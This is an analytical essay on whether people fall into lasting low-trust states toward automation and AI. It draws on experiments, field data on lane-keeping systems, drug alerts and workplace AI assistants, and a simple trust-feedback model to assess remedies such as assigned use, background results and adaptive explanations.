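Average trust can also look unresponsive because many people don't change their ratings. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel-planning and picture questions, with ten trials of each. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

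The rating didn't change after 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. On average, ratings moved about half as far as Bayes' rule would require (a slope of 0.49). Among only the ratings that did change, the slope was 0.95, close to the full amount. A weak average response can therefore come from many ratings that don't change and a smaller number that change strongly.

People were more likely to change their rating of the AI after a larger surprise. Those who never changed their rating ended a task an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else. They hadn't been right from the start, and they hadn't simply received less surprising feedback.

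Ratings changed about as often after trials on which people had rejected the AI's answer (33%) as after trials on which they had used it (30%). One would expect similar rates with mode-independent automation, because participants saw the outcome whether or not they used the AI's answer.

Biswas and colleagues distinguish a belief that doesn't respond to feedback from a belief that changes without affecting reliance. The second would call for a different remedy, but they didn't model reliance jointly with belief, so their analysis doesn't show how often it occurs. They also warn that an unchanged rating doesn't prove an unchanged belief, because a person may round to the nearest ten or not bother to move the slider for a small change of mind. The same habits could partly explain the flat trust ratings in the colour experiments, which would make it less puzzling that reliance changed while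 the ratings didn't.

### What would show a true trap?

An experiment could test for a trap by raising and lowering the automation's reliability over the same range. In the simple feedback model's worked example, the high-trust state disappears when capability drops below about 0.78. An operator whose controller improves from 50% to 90% would end with trust of 0.21, while one whose controller declines from 100% to 90% would end with 0.89.

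Slow learning can produce a similar difference, so the speed of the change in reliability matters. Suppose trust moves 1% of the way toward the aid's reliability on each trial. In the colour experiments, reliability changed by ten points every 50 trials, or 0.2 points per trial, so trust would eventually lag by about 0.2/0.01 = 20 points. It would be 20 points too low as reliability rose and 20 points too high as it fell, a difference of 40 points at the same reliability, even with only one steady level of trust. If the change took ten times as long, the difference would shrink to four points. A difference caused by two stable levels would remain large, unless the change was so slow that people had time to escape the low state by chance.

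The experiment would also have to show half the participants how the automation performs only when they use it, and show the other half regardless, as in the test that separates a trap from a low baseline. If the second half also show a lasting difference, as the feedback experiment suggests they might, first impressions or habit would be a better explanation than a trap.

Once trust has settled at a low level, the experimenter should disturb it by requiring the operator to use the automation for a short period. In the worked example with a learning rate of 0.1, three uses of the good controller raise trust from 0.21 to about 0.40, after which it would fall back. Ten uses raise it to about 0.66, which is above the unstable level, so it would keep rising. If trust were low only because the operator lacked information, it would stay at 0.40 after the three uses until the operator next used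 the controller.

The follow-up has to be long enough to tell these outcomes apart. If trust closes 1% of the remaining gap on each trial, it needs about 300 trials to close 95% of the original gap, even when the person sees every result. In the low state of the worked example, the operator uses the controller only once in 59 occasions, so they would see its results about five times in 300 occasions. Researchers would also need to examine each person's trust separately.

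Existing experiments have covered parts of this design.

| Experiment | Reliability raised and lowered over one range? | Does reliance control what people see? | Brief disturbance? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray's plant | No | Partly, because operators can choose manual control | Yes, two faults | 60 trials over three days |
| Rittenberg and colleagues' first experiment | Yes, in separate groups | No | No | 300 trials |
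| Holland and colleagues | Yes, in separate groups | No | No | 300 trials |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes, in separate groups | No | No | 300 trials |
| Ebinger and colleagues | No | Partly, because drivers can take over | Yes, two swerves | One drive of about 15 minutes |

None of these experiments combines all the necessary parts. In the experiments with strangers and cartoon bees, people's choices controlled what they saw, but the strangers and bees didn't improve during the task. A modest change to the colour task would fill much of the gap. Participants could decide before each picture whether to hand it to the aid, and half of them would see the aid's answer only for the pictures they handed over.

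## Is lasting distrust found in systems already in use?

Plenty of automation goes unused after people buy or install it, but field studies haven't shown that a low-trust trap is the reason. Most of them record how many people use a system on a single date, so they can't show whether use is steady, rising or falling. Even a steady level of use wouldn't show that the same people remain non-users. Suppose half the owners of a system have it on, and every month 10% of them switch it off while 10% of the other owners switch it on. The share using it stays at half, but an owner who switches it off turns it back on after ten months on average.

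Usage figures also don't show how capable the system was, or whether people left it off because of distrust, cost, habit or lack of need.

### Lane systems that drivers switched off

The clearest case of use recovering comes from cars. Lane departure warning alerts a driver who drifts out of the lane without signalling, and lane departure prevention also steers or brakes lightly to keep the car in its lane. Many drivers disliked the early versions. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, describes a check of Hondas brought to dealerships for service. Only a third had lane departure warning on, but all except one had forward collision warning on, so the owners weren't rejecting warnings in general.

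In 2016, the Institute's researchers checked cars from nine manufacturers and found lane systems switched on in 51% of them. In a similar check of 2,384 cars in 2023, 87% had the system on (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024, *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*).

The early systems were modestly useful. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that they reduced relevant crashes by 11% and those with injuries by 21%, and the benefit might have been larger if drivers had kept the warnings on. Switching them off was therefore often disuse, but drivers could hardly have known that. They can't see what a lane system would have done while it was off, and they can seldom tell when one that is on has prevented a crash. They do notice a beep whenever they change lanes without signalling. This kind of annoyance,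 more than doubt about whether the system works, is a main reason they turn warnings off.

Manufacturers made several changes between the two checks. The share of cars with lane departure prevention rose from 44% to 99%. More manufacturers used a vibrating steering wheel instead of a beep, and slightly over half of the 2023 cars had the off switch in a settings menu, where reaching it takes several steps. Cox and colleagues found that systems turned off through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those turned off with a button.

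A rough calculation suggests that these changes explain only part of the rise. In 2016, cars with prevention were 35% more likely to have the system on than cars with warnings alone. Given the overall rate of 51%, that implies about 60% for cars with prevention and 44% for the rest. If every car had had prevention, use would therefore have been about 60%. Raising use by 15% in the half of cars with a menu brings this to about 64%. Vibrating alerts might add a few more points, but the total would still be well below 87%.

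The mix of cars also affects the overall rate, because Mazdas and Volvos each made up about a third of the 2023 sample and their owners seldom switched lane systems off. Even without the Mazdas, nearly all of which had the system on, the rate was about 82%. Cox and colleagues also compared each make with its own earlier figure and found that use of lane departure prevention had risen among Fords, Hondas and Volvos.

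These data don't show individual drivers regaining trust. The 2023 sample contained only model years 2017 to 2023, so nearly all the cars were different from those in the earlier check. A driver who switched off a beeping system may have left it off until they sold the car. If their next car came with a better system already on, they would have experienced the improvement without deciding to try it. In Gao and Lee's model, this amounts to returning the operator to automatic control. The better design and this reset came at the same time, so the data can't separate their effects.

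In Cox and colleagues' data, the lane system was 2% less likely to be on for each extra 10,000 miles on the odometer. Some owners may lose patience with it as they gain experience, but at that rate a car with 50,000 miles would still be about 90% as likely as a new car to have the system on.

Factory settings can keep use low even when drivers don't distrust a system. Audible speed warnings were on in only 14% of the cars that offered them, yet IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that 60% of drivers who had never used speeding alerts said they would find them acceptable. At least one Mazda model left the factory with its speed warnings off. Only 2% of the Mazdas in the study had the audible warning on, so many of their owners had probably never heard it.

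Some Tesla owners describe something closer to the pump operator's situation. Koskinen, Lyyra and colleagues studied forum discussions about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, and described their findings on the LSE Business Review blog. Drivers who reported similar incidents reacted very differently. Some learned when to expect trouble and grew more confident, while others kept using Autopilot but found it stressful. Another group had no trust in Autopilot and switched off some or all of its features, and some regretted paying for them. Tesla updates the software often, so these drivers could have missed later improvements. The study doesn't report how common each reaction was and can't show whether anyone turned the features back on.

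### Drug alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software warns clinicians when two drugs may interact harmfully, but they override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

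Low use can also continue long after a system's launch. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) cites an average uptake of 34.2% for software that advises clinicians, including drug alerts. The review itself covers systems up to 18 years after launch and includes reports of clinicians working around a system's limitations after more than five years. But it mostly compares different systems at different ages, so it can't show how use of any one system changed.

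*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review, describes the accuracy of drug alerts as variable and their effect on patients as unproven. Clinicians are often right to override these alerts. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so clinicians' distrust was warranted in some settings, while in others most overrides were mistakes. An override rate of 80% could occur in either kind of setting, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the distrust is warranted.

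Clinicians keep seeing alerts even if they ignore earlier ones, whereas the pump operator can lose contact with the system by distrusting it. But clinicians may never learn whether an alert they dismissed was correct, because any harm may appear days later or under another doctor's care.

#### Why most alarms about a rare hazard are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare enough. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software flags 99% of dangerous prescriptions and 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 prescriptions, 100 are dangerous and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real.

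In general, if *p* is the share of cases with the hazard, *h* is the share of hazards that set off an alarm and *f* is the share of safe cases that do, the proportion of alarms that are real is

*hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

The table shows this proportion for a detector that catches 99% of hazards.

| How common the hazard is | Real alarms if *f* = 1% | Real alarms if *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
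| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

Whether people should ignore such alarms depends on how serious the potential harm is. If 9% are real, a clinician has to check about eleven to find one dangerous prescription, which is worth doing if the harm prevented outweighs the trouble of checking. It may therefore be reasonable to ignore alarms about an interaction that causes mild nausea but not equally unreliable alarms about one that can kill.

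People who judge a detector by its alarms may also fail to notice when it improves. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% only raises the share of alarms that are real from 9% to 17%. Someone who checked ten alarms after the improvement would still have a 16% chance of finding all ten false.

Limiting alarms to riskier cases can help more. If the software used laboratory results to check only a group of patients in which one prescription in 50 is dangerous, 67% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, but it would miss dangerous prescriptions outside that group. O'Sullivan and colleagues list this use of patient data and selecting alerts by severity among the common remedies for ignored alerts.

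Clinicians tend to accept a larger share of alerts after changes like these, but that doesn't prove they trust the software more. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts are important, and clinicians accept 14 of those and 6 of the 80 trivial ones. They accept 20% overall, close to the rate in the review. If the hospital removes 60 of the trivial alerts and clinicians treat the rest as before, they accept 15.5 of the remaining 40, and the acceptance rate nearly doubles to 39%.

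False alarms are an even greater problem in cockpits, where the hazard is rarer. If an aircraft were about to hit the ground on one flight in 10,000, and a collision-avoidance system intervened needlessly on one flight in 1,000, 91% of its interventions would be needless. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) studied test pilots of a US Air Force system that pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Their trust depended partly on the system not intervening needlessly, and also on training and on whether its manoeuvres resembled what the pilots would have done themselves. These findings help explain how designers can earn trust, but they don't include how often pilots used the system or whether distrust lasted.

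Low use of automation in a cockpit wouldn't be enough to show distrust, because Ranes and colleagues found that trust didn't predict use among the aviators they studied, although the aviators performed better when they used automation more.

### AI assistants at work

Among software developers, use of AI rose while trust in it fell. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of surveyed developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29% by 2025. It also gives a slightly different count for 2025, with 33% trusting AI's accuracy and 46% distrusting it.

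These developers, like the students who relied on AI systems despite distrusting them, had many chances to notice improvements. They could also often check AI-written code by running it.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents reported some trust, compared with 31% a year earlier, but the answer options had changed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The most popular answer in 2026, chosen by 48%, was that they trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it. A developer with that view could reasonably have reported distrust in 2025. The share with a favourable attitude to AI tools rose only from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, after falling from 72% in 2024.

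Many people in the wider workforce rarely use AI. In a February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees, Gallup found that 13% used it daily and 28% at least a few times a week. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found in the summer that 55% of US workers used it less than once a month or not at all. A third of workers used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week, so it was capable enough to help many people, though this doesn't show that it would have helped the others.

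Use can be low even when an employer supplies the assistant. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, customer service agents followed an AI assistant's suggestions at least partly in 28.7% of chats when each agent's working day was weighted equally. The figure was 21.5% when all chats were pooled, so agents with more chats in a day tended to use the assistant less, perhaps because they were too busy to read its suggestions. The measure counts only suggestions that agents followed, so some of the apparent non-use may be agents sensibly rejecting bad suggestions.

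#### Why some workers don't use AI

Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports Gallup's findings on why some workers rarely or never use AI even though their organisations make AI tools available, which largely rules out cost as an explanation. Workers could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer their current way of working | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
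| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Only the last of these reasons is close to distrust of AI's capability, and some people who gave it may be right about their own jobs. Better models might not change the minds of people with ethical objections, who may already think the tools work well.

Lack of need can't explain all non-use either. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of the occupations and tasks where generative AI has been adopted, fewer than half of workers use it. People doing very similar work therefore often make different choices about whether to use it.

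Workplace support may account for some of this difference. Among employees with access to AI, 78% of those who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. For clear workplace policies on AI, the figures were 68% and 47%. Support may encourage use, but people who already like AI may also be more likely to notice support for it.

Workers who tried AI and gave up are the most likely to be in a low-trust trap. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won't use it* (2026), about a quarter of non-users with access to AI tools had used AI at work and didn't find it helpful. The poll results don't show when they tried it or whether a newer model would help them.

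A person can also reject AI for one task and use it for another. Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer quoted in the same article, uses ChatGPT to make her letters more diplomatic, but when she tried AI tools for legal research, they invented information. She would still count as a user in a survey. If she stopped trying AI for research, she could miss improvements in how well it does that task, as could the operator who runs every start-up by hand.

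#### Do people come back after a bad start?

People often stop using an AI tool after a bad first experience. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analysed logs from Asta, which helps researchers find and summarise papers. First-time users who ran into a serious error had a 10% chance of returning, compared with 53% for those whose first attempt succeeded.

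The hot stove effect predicts this pattern, and the difference is large. Still, nearly half of the people whose first attempt succeeded didn't return either, so many users must leave for other reasons. People with unusual requests may also have been both more likely to get errors and less likely to need the tool again. The comparison shows how often people came back, but not what they thought of Asta or whether those who left would have returned to a more reliable version.

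*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates, found that the number of errors didn't predict when students stopped using the chatbot. They tended to stop when it kept apologising without fixing a mistake. Students who changed their prompts after it told them about a limitation were more likely to keep using it.

How people interpret a failure also seems to depend on how much they already use AI. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) compared software developers who used AI often with those who seldom did. The infrequent users gave up much more quickly when they had a problem, and many who already expected little took the problem as proof of the tool's limits. Some spent little time learning to use AI, so they saw little benefit and kept their low opinion of it. This closely resembles the loop between trust and reliance, but it doesn't establish whether low trust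 or low use came first. Developers whose work is poorly suited to AI would also use it less and see less benefit.

More experience doesn't always improve people's opinion of a tool. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed employees of a state transport department through an eight-week trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. They rated it less useful after using it, although they also worried less about its accuracy. Some of the decline in use after a trial may therefore come from people understanding better what the tool is good for.

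There is little direct evidence about people who gave up on an early model and later tried a better one. ChatGPT's earliest users sent fewer messages during 2023, but their use began to grow again in late 2024 and reached a new high by mid-2025, after the models had improved considerably. The lane-system data can't show this kind of recovery within one group of users. But the total could have risen because lapsed users returned or because those who had never left sent more messages. To find out, a company would have to track accounts that became inactive after a failure and count how many became active again once a better model was available. Even a high return rate wouldn't show that users had discovered the improvement themselves, since many would have heard about the new model from colleagues or the news.

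## How can a low-trust state be escaped or avoided?

Before trying to raise an operator's trust, plant managers should check whether the distrust is warranted, because some remedies raise trust in a bad controller as readily as in a good one. This means comparing the controller's results with the operator's on the same kind of work, which takes a lot of data. If the controller succeeds on 90% of occasions and the operator on 80%, an evaluator needs about 200 occasions for each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The evaluator should also compare them separately for start-ups and steady running.

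Success rates can mislead when some mistakes are worse than others. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched simulated buildings with a robot that recommended light or heavy armour. A search in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen inside. Half the buildings had gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time. When it recommended light armour, there was a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, 2 seconds longer than wearing heavy armour.

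A person with no other information would therefore have done better to ignore the robot and wear heavy armour everywhere. Its advice to wear light armour would have been worth following only if that advice had been right more than 80% of the time. Persuading people to comply with the robot would have slowed them down, even though it was right far more than half the time.

### Showing performance without reliance

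If the automation is better than manual control, the most direct remedy is to let operators see how it performs while they work by hand. A plant could run the automation in the background, record what it would have done and show operators how well that would have worked.

In the two-state example, a controller that succeeds on 90% of occasions has a reputation of 0.2, and an operator's trust can get stuck at 0.21. Suppose the operator sees a background result on a share *v* of the occasions on which they work by hand. The chance of seeing how the controller performs on a given occasion is then

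*v* + (1 − *v*)*u*(*T*),

where *u*(*T*) is how often the operator chooses to use it. The low state disappears once *v* is just over 17%. This assumes that people learn as much from a background result as from using the controller themselves. If a background result counts for only half as much, the required share doubles to about 34%.

Running automation in the background, without acting on its output, works better for systems that give advice than for systems that control equipment. If a program forecasts demand, operators can check its unused forecasts against the actual demand. A pump controller is harder to check because its settings would have changed the flow. Somebody has to simulate how the flow would have responded, and an operator who distrusts the controller may distrust the simulation too.

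There is better evidence about a related remedy, telling people how the automation's advice turned out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared this outcome feedback with explanations in two online experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then revised their estimates after seeing those of an AI that was about 79% accurate. Some learned after each revision what the couple had decided, some saw charts of the factors behind the AI's estimates, and others got both or neither.

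Feedback made participants move further towards the AI's estimates, by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The charts had at most about half that effect, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. Giving participants both feedback and charts had no detectable extra effect.

Participants' accuracy improved less than their reliance on the AI did. Feedback reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. Feedback also made their revisions more extreme. The share that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People who had followed the AI and then learned that their own first estimate was better trusted the AI much less on later couples and often went against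 its advice.

These participants didn't start out distrustful, and each made only ten estimates that counted. In Holland and Neyedli's longer experiment, trust ratings didn't follow an aid's reliability even though participants saw the correct answer every time. Feedback can evidently increase reliance on a good aid, but it may not make a distrustful person's trust match the aid's capability.

Giving people more detail doesn't always raise their trust either. Akash and colleagues varied how much information their robot showed. The simplest display showed only the robot's finding and recommendation, a fuller one added a sensor reading, and the fullest also included seven thermal images from inside the building. In a model fitted to 196 people's choices, the fullest display was usually the most likely to move someone from high trust to low trust, because the images helped people notice bad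 advice. People made their best decisions with this display, but they also took the longest.

### Guaranteeing some use

A supervisor can also keep evidence coming by requiring some use. Suppose the supervisor assigns the controller on a randomly chosen share *f* of occasions and lets the operator decide on the rest. The steady-state condition becomes

*T* = *m* + (*q* − *m*)[*f* + (1 − *f*)*u*(*T*)],

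where *m* is the controller's reputation and *q* its capability. Assigned use appears in this equation exactly as background results would, so it also removes the low state at just over 17%. Assigning 10% isn't enough, as it only raises the low state from 0.21 to about 0.30.

A minimum quota works much less well than random assignment. If operators must use the controller on at least 17% of occasions but can choose which ones, a distrustful operator meets the quota and stops. Trust then settles at 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.32. The quota would have to reach about 50% to remove the low-trust state. Random assignment works better because any voluntary use adds to the assigned use, so a small rise in trust immediately brings in extra evidence, whereas voluntary use under a quota adds nothing until it exceeds the minimum.

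A short, concentrated trial takes fewer assigned uses than a thin schedule, because trust has less time to drift back between them. With a learning rate of 0.1, average trust takes the following time to climb from 0.21 past the unstable level of 0.55:

| Share of occasions assigned | Occasions needed | Assigned uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 95 | About 19 |
| 50% | About 16 | About 8 |
| 100% | 7 | 7 |

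The supervisor can then stop assigning the controller, and trust keeps rising by itself.

Relying on seven uses is risky, however, because a controller that works nine times out of ten has only a 48% chance of completing seven without a failure. A failure also leaves trust lower if it comes late. Suppose each success moves trust 10% of the way to 1 and each failure moves it 10% of the way to 0. Six successes and one failure leave trust at 0.57 if the failure comes first and at 0.52 if it comes last, so the same record can lead to escape or to a relapse.

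It is better for the supervisor to choose a longer trial in advance than to extend the trial until it ends well, because that would give the operator a biased sample. After 20 uses, trust averages 0.82, and a failure on the last use lowers it by less than 0.1.

There is little direct evidence for assigned use. Drivers who bought a new car with its lane system already switched on were in effect given a compulsory trial, but the systems had also improved, so the effect of the trial is hard to isolate. Employees in the eight-week Copilot trial rated it less useful afterwards. A trial should have that effect if people's expectations were too high, so a plant that assigns use has to be prepared for operators to confirm their doubts.

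Compulsory use also imposes a risk on people who may not have agreed to it. If the controller succeeds on 40% of occasions and the operator on 55%, a 20-use trial produces three fewer successes on average, which a plant can easily tolerate. But if each use also carries a 1% chance of damage as bad as losing a thousand successes, the average loss grows by the equivalent of another 200. In a hospital, patients would bear that risk. Starting with low-stakes tasks or simulators is safer, though operators may attribute the controller's success there to the easy conditions.

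### Improving the automation's reputation

Training, published track records and colleagues' experience can change the impression that people have of automation when they aren't using it. In the simple model, this has the same effect on a good controller as assigned use. The steady-state condition with assigned use can be rewritten as

*T* = *m*′ + (*q* − *m*′)*u*(*T*), with *m*′ = *m* + *f*(*q* − *m*).

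With *f* at 17%, *m*′ is 0.32, so raising the controller's reputation from 0.20 to 0.32 would remove the low state without any compulsory use. This increase is modest for a controller that succeeds nine times out of ten, but it has to last. A talk that raises an operator's trust for a week without changing the reputation will have no lasting effect.

When the controller is bad, raising its reputation can do more harm than assigning it on some occasions. Suppose again that the operator succeeds on 55% of occasions and the controller on 40%. Assigning the controller on 17% of occasions leaves trust at about 0.24 and loses about three successes per hundred occasions. If a campaign instead raises the controller's reputation to 0.8, trust settles at about 0.57, and the operator uses the controller more than half the time and loses between eight and nine successes per hundred. This happens because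 experience moves trust towards the controller's real capability, whereas a reputation can move trust in any direction, whether or not it is accurate.

Ahn and colleagues cite experiments in which people's trust depended on both the accuracy they were told about and the accuracy they observed. But when Dzindolet and colleagues told students about a better aid, most still rejected it, and Gao and Lee's students relied less on their own model after seeing another user's forecasts. A track record is probably most convincing when it covers the operator's own kind of work and includes the failures.

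### Lowering the stakes of trying

People may try automation sooner if they can change or undo what it does. In the simple model, this lowers the trust level at which the operator uses the controller half the time. The low-trust trap disappears once that level falls from 0.55 to below about 0.45.

In Gao and Lee's model, lower stakes correspond to a lower threshold for switching. An operator who thinks the automation is somewhat better than manual control, but not by enough to switch, will switch once the threshold is low enough. An operator who thinks it is worse will switch only by chance, even at a threshold of zero. In the model's worked example, the operator rates the automation at 0.5 and their own skill at 0.6. Halving the threshold from 0.27 to 0.135 cuts this operator's average wait to return to the automation by chance from about 100 updates to just under 20.

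All of Ahn and colleagues' participants could follow as much or as little of the AI's advice as they liked, so the experiments can't show how much this freedom contributed to reliance.

Being able to undo a decision protects people only if they notice the mistake in time. A developer can run AI-written code to check it before using it, but an operator can't recover a batch of juice after an automatic controller has burned it.

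### Adapting the help to the user

A designer can help distrustful people make better use of advice without trying to raise their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from their symptoms. Participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and made a final choice. They then learned which answer was correct and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was low, the doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times.

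Some participants saw a short explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever their trust was below 5. In those cases, the explanations reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. Showing an explanation every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate, perhaps because it exposed them to many misleading explanations.

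The explanations helped most when the AI was overconfident, even though it was reasonable to distrust that AI. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 67% for participants working alone. Each science question had two options, so when a participant and the AI disagreed, one of them was right, and in about 53% of those cases it was the participant. Rejecting all of the AI's advice would have been slightly better than accepting all of it. Participants must therefore have gained by telling good advice from bad more often, not simply by accepting more of it.

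Part of the benefit may have come from extra time to think, because participants who saw an explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a 10-second "AI is thinking" message didn't help when trust was low, but they showed it before the advice. They tested a pause after the advice only when trust was high, where it reduced over-reliance. Testing the same pause when trust is low would show how much the explanation itself contributes.

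They also repeated the science task with a real language model, which showed supporting explanations at low trust and reasons for doubt at high trust. At low trust, participants rejected 44% of correct advice with the explanations and 65% without them. These results concern decisions made while trust was low and don't show whether trust then rose and stayed up. The method may therefore help people make better decisions in a low-trust state without ending that state.

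The method also depends on knowing how much a person trusts the system. Participants rated their trust after every question, which few people would tolerate at work. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interactions instead, their best estimate correlated with the ratings at only 0.51 on new data.

Akash and colleagues built a system that estimated people's trust and workload from their choices and response times, then chose how much detail the robot should show. They tested three versions on 197 people. Decision quality and speed were both between the levels seen when the robot always showed the least detail and when it always showed the most. The adaptive versions offered a useful compromise, but a team that cares only about correct decisions would do better to always show the most detail.

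#### Withholding some advice

An AI that withholds advice on some decisions can keep experienced users accepting its advice on others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. For about half the participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then counted how often people changed their answer to match the AI's on the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

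Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance was 38.2% when the AI always gave advice and 53.3% when it sometimes withheld it. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the second group was about three times as large, the two differences almost exactly cancel out across the whole sample.

Among the self-rated experts, sometimes withholding advice mainly prevented a decline in acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later, although the advice was always sound. Those who sometimes got no advice accepted 61% early on and 67% later, and were also more likely to end up with a good answer.

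This change in reliance doesn't seem to reflect a change in trust, because withholding advice had no clear effect on the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations. Wolczynski and colleagues think withholding advice made the work less tiring. The experts did report less mental effort, but in the researchers' analysis this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose, and most of the rise remains unexplained.

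### Do apologies restore trust?

Apologies have a small effect at best. A meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants found that robots' attempts to repair trust were better overall than no attempt, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood nevertheless considers the effect too small to matter in practice (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

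Single experiments can give a more hopeful impression. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. Average trust fell from 76.5 out of 100 to 57.0 when the robot failed to deliver a brick. After the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust recovered 38% of the loss.

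The study had no comparison group without an apology, so some of this recovery might have happened anyway. After the apology for the delivery failure, ratings of how warm and pleasant the robot was improved more than ratings of its competence, returning to the high 70s while competence ratings rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. An operator deciding whether to switch on a pump controller needs to know whether it works, and an apology provides no evidence of that.

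In the simple model, an apology raises trust once and leaves everything else unchanged. If it raised a trapped operator's trust from 0.21 to 0.30, half the gain would disappear within about nine occasions. An apology can still help if it persuades the operator to give the controller a proper trial.

The effect also depends on what the robot says and how often it has failed. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective as failures accumulated, and in which denying a fault was sometimes worse than saying nothing. In an online study, *Robot Broken Promise?*, trust fell further when a robot broke a promise than when it had only apologised. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) concludes that trust is harder to repair after a deliberate choice than after an error. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that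 compensation worked best after a robot had repeatedly broken people's trust. Unlike an apology, compensation reduces the user's loss.

### Launching automation without creating distrust

A low-trust state is easier to avoid than to escape, and a developer's main choice is how good the automation must be before anyone uses it. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust in an improving aid rose only when the aid started out reasonably reliable. The simple model suggests why releasing automation too early can cause lasting distrust. Suppose new users start with trust of 0.7, and the first version succeeds on 60% of occasions. With the example's other values, average trust falls below the unstable level on the 11th occasion. Upgrading the automation to 90% success would let trust recover if the upgrade came after ten occasions, but not after eleven.

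Akash and colleagues note that a reliability of about 70% can be enough for aids that only gather or analyse information, but their own robot's advice to wear light armour broke even only at 80%. Developers should work out this break-even point for the decisions users will face and test the automation against it before release.

The severity and timing of errors matter as well as their number. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images labelled by an AI. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which came first, last or in between. Participants acted as a military operator looking for threats or a social media moderator protecting children, and at the end rated their trust from 1 to 5.

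Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the AI made a serious error on the last image, compared with 3.35 when the error on that image was minor. The effect was clear only in the military task, where trust was about 0.9 points lower after a serious final error than after a minor one. Some moderators who had seen a serious error at the start said that the AI's later accuracy had restored their trust.

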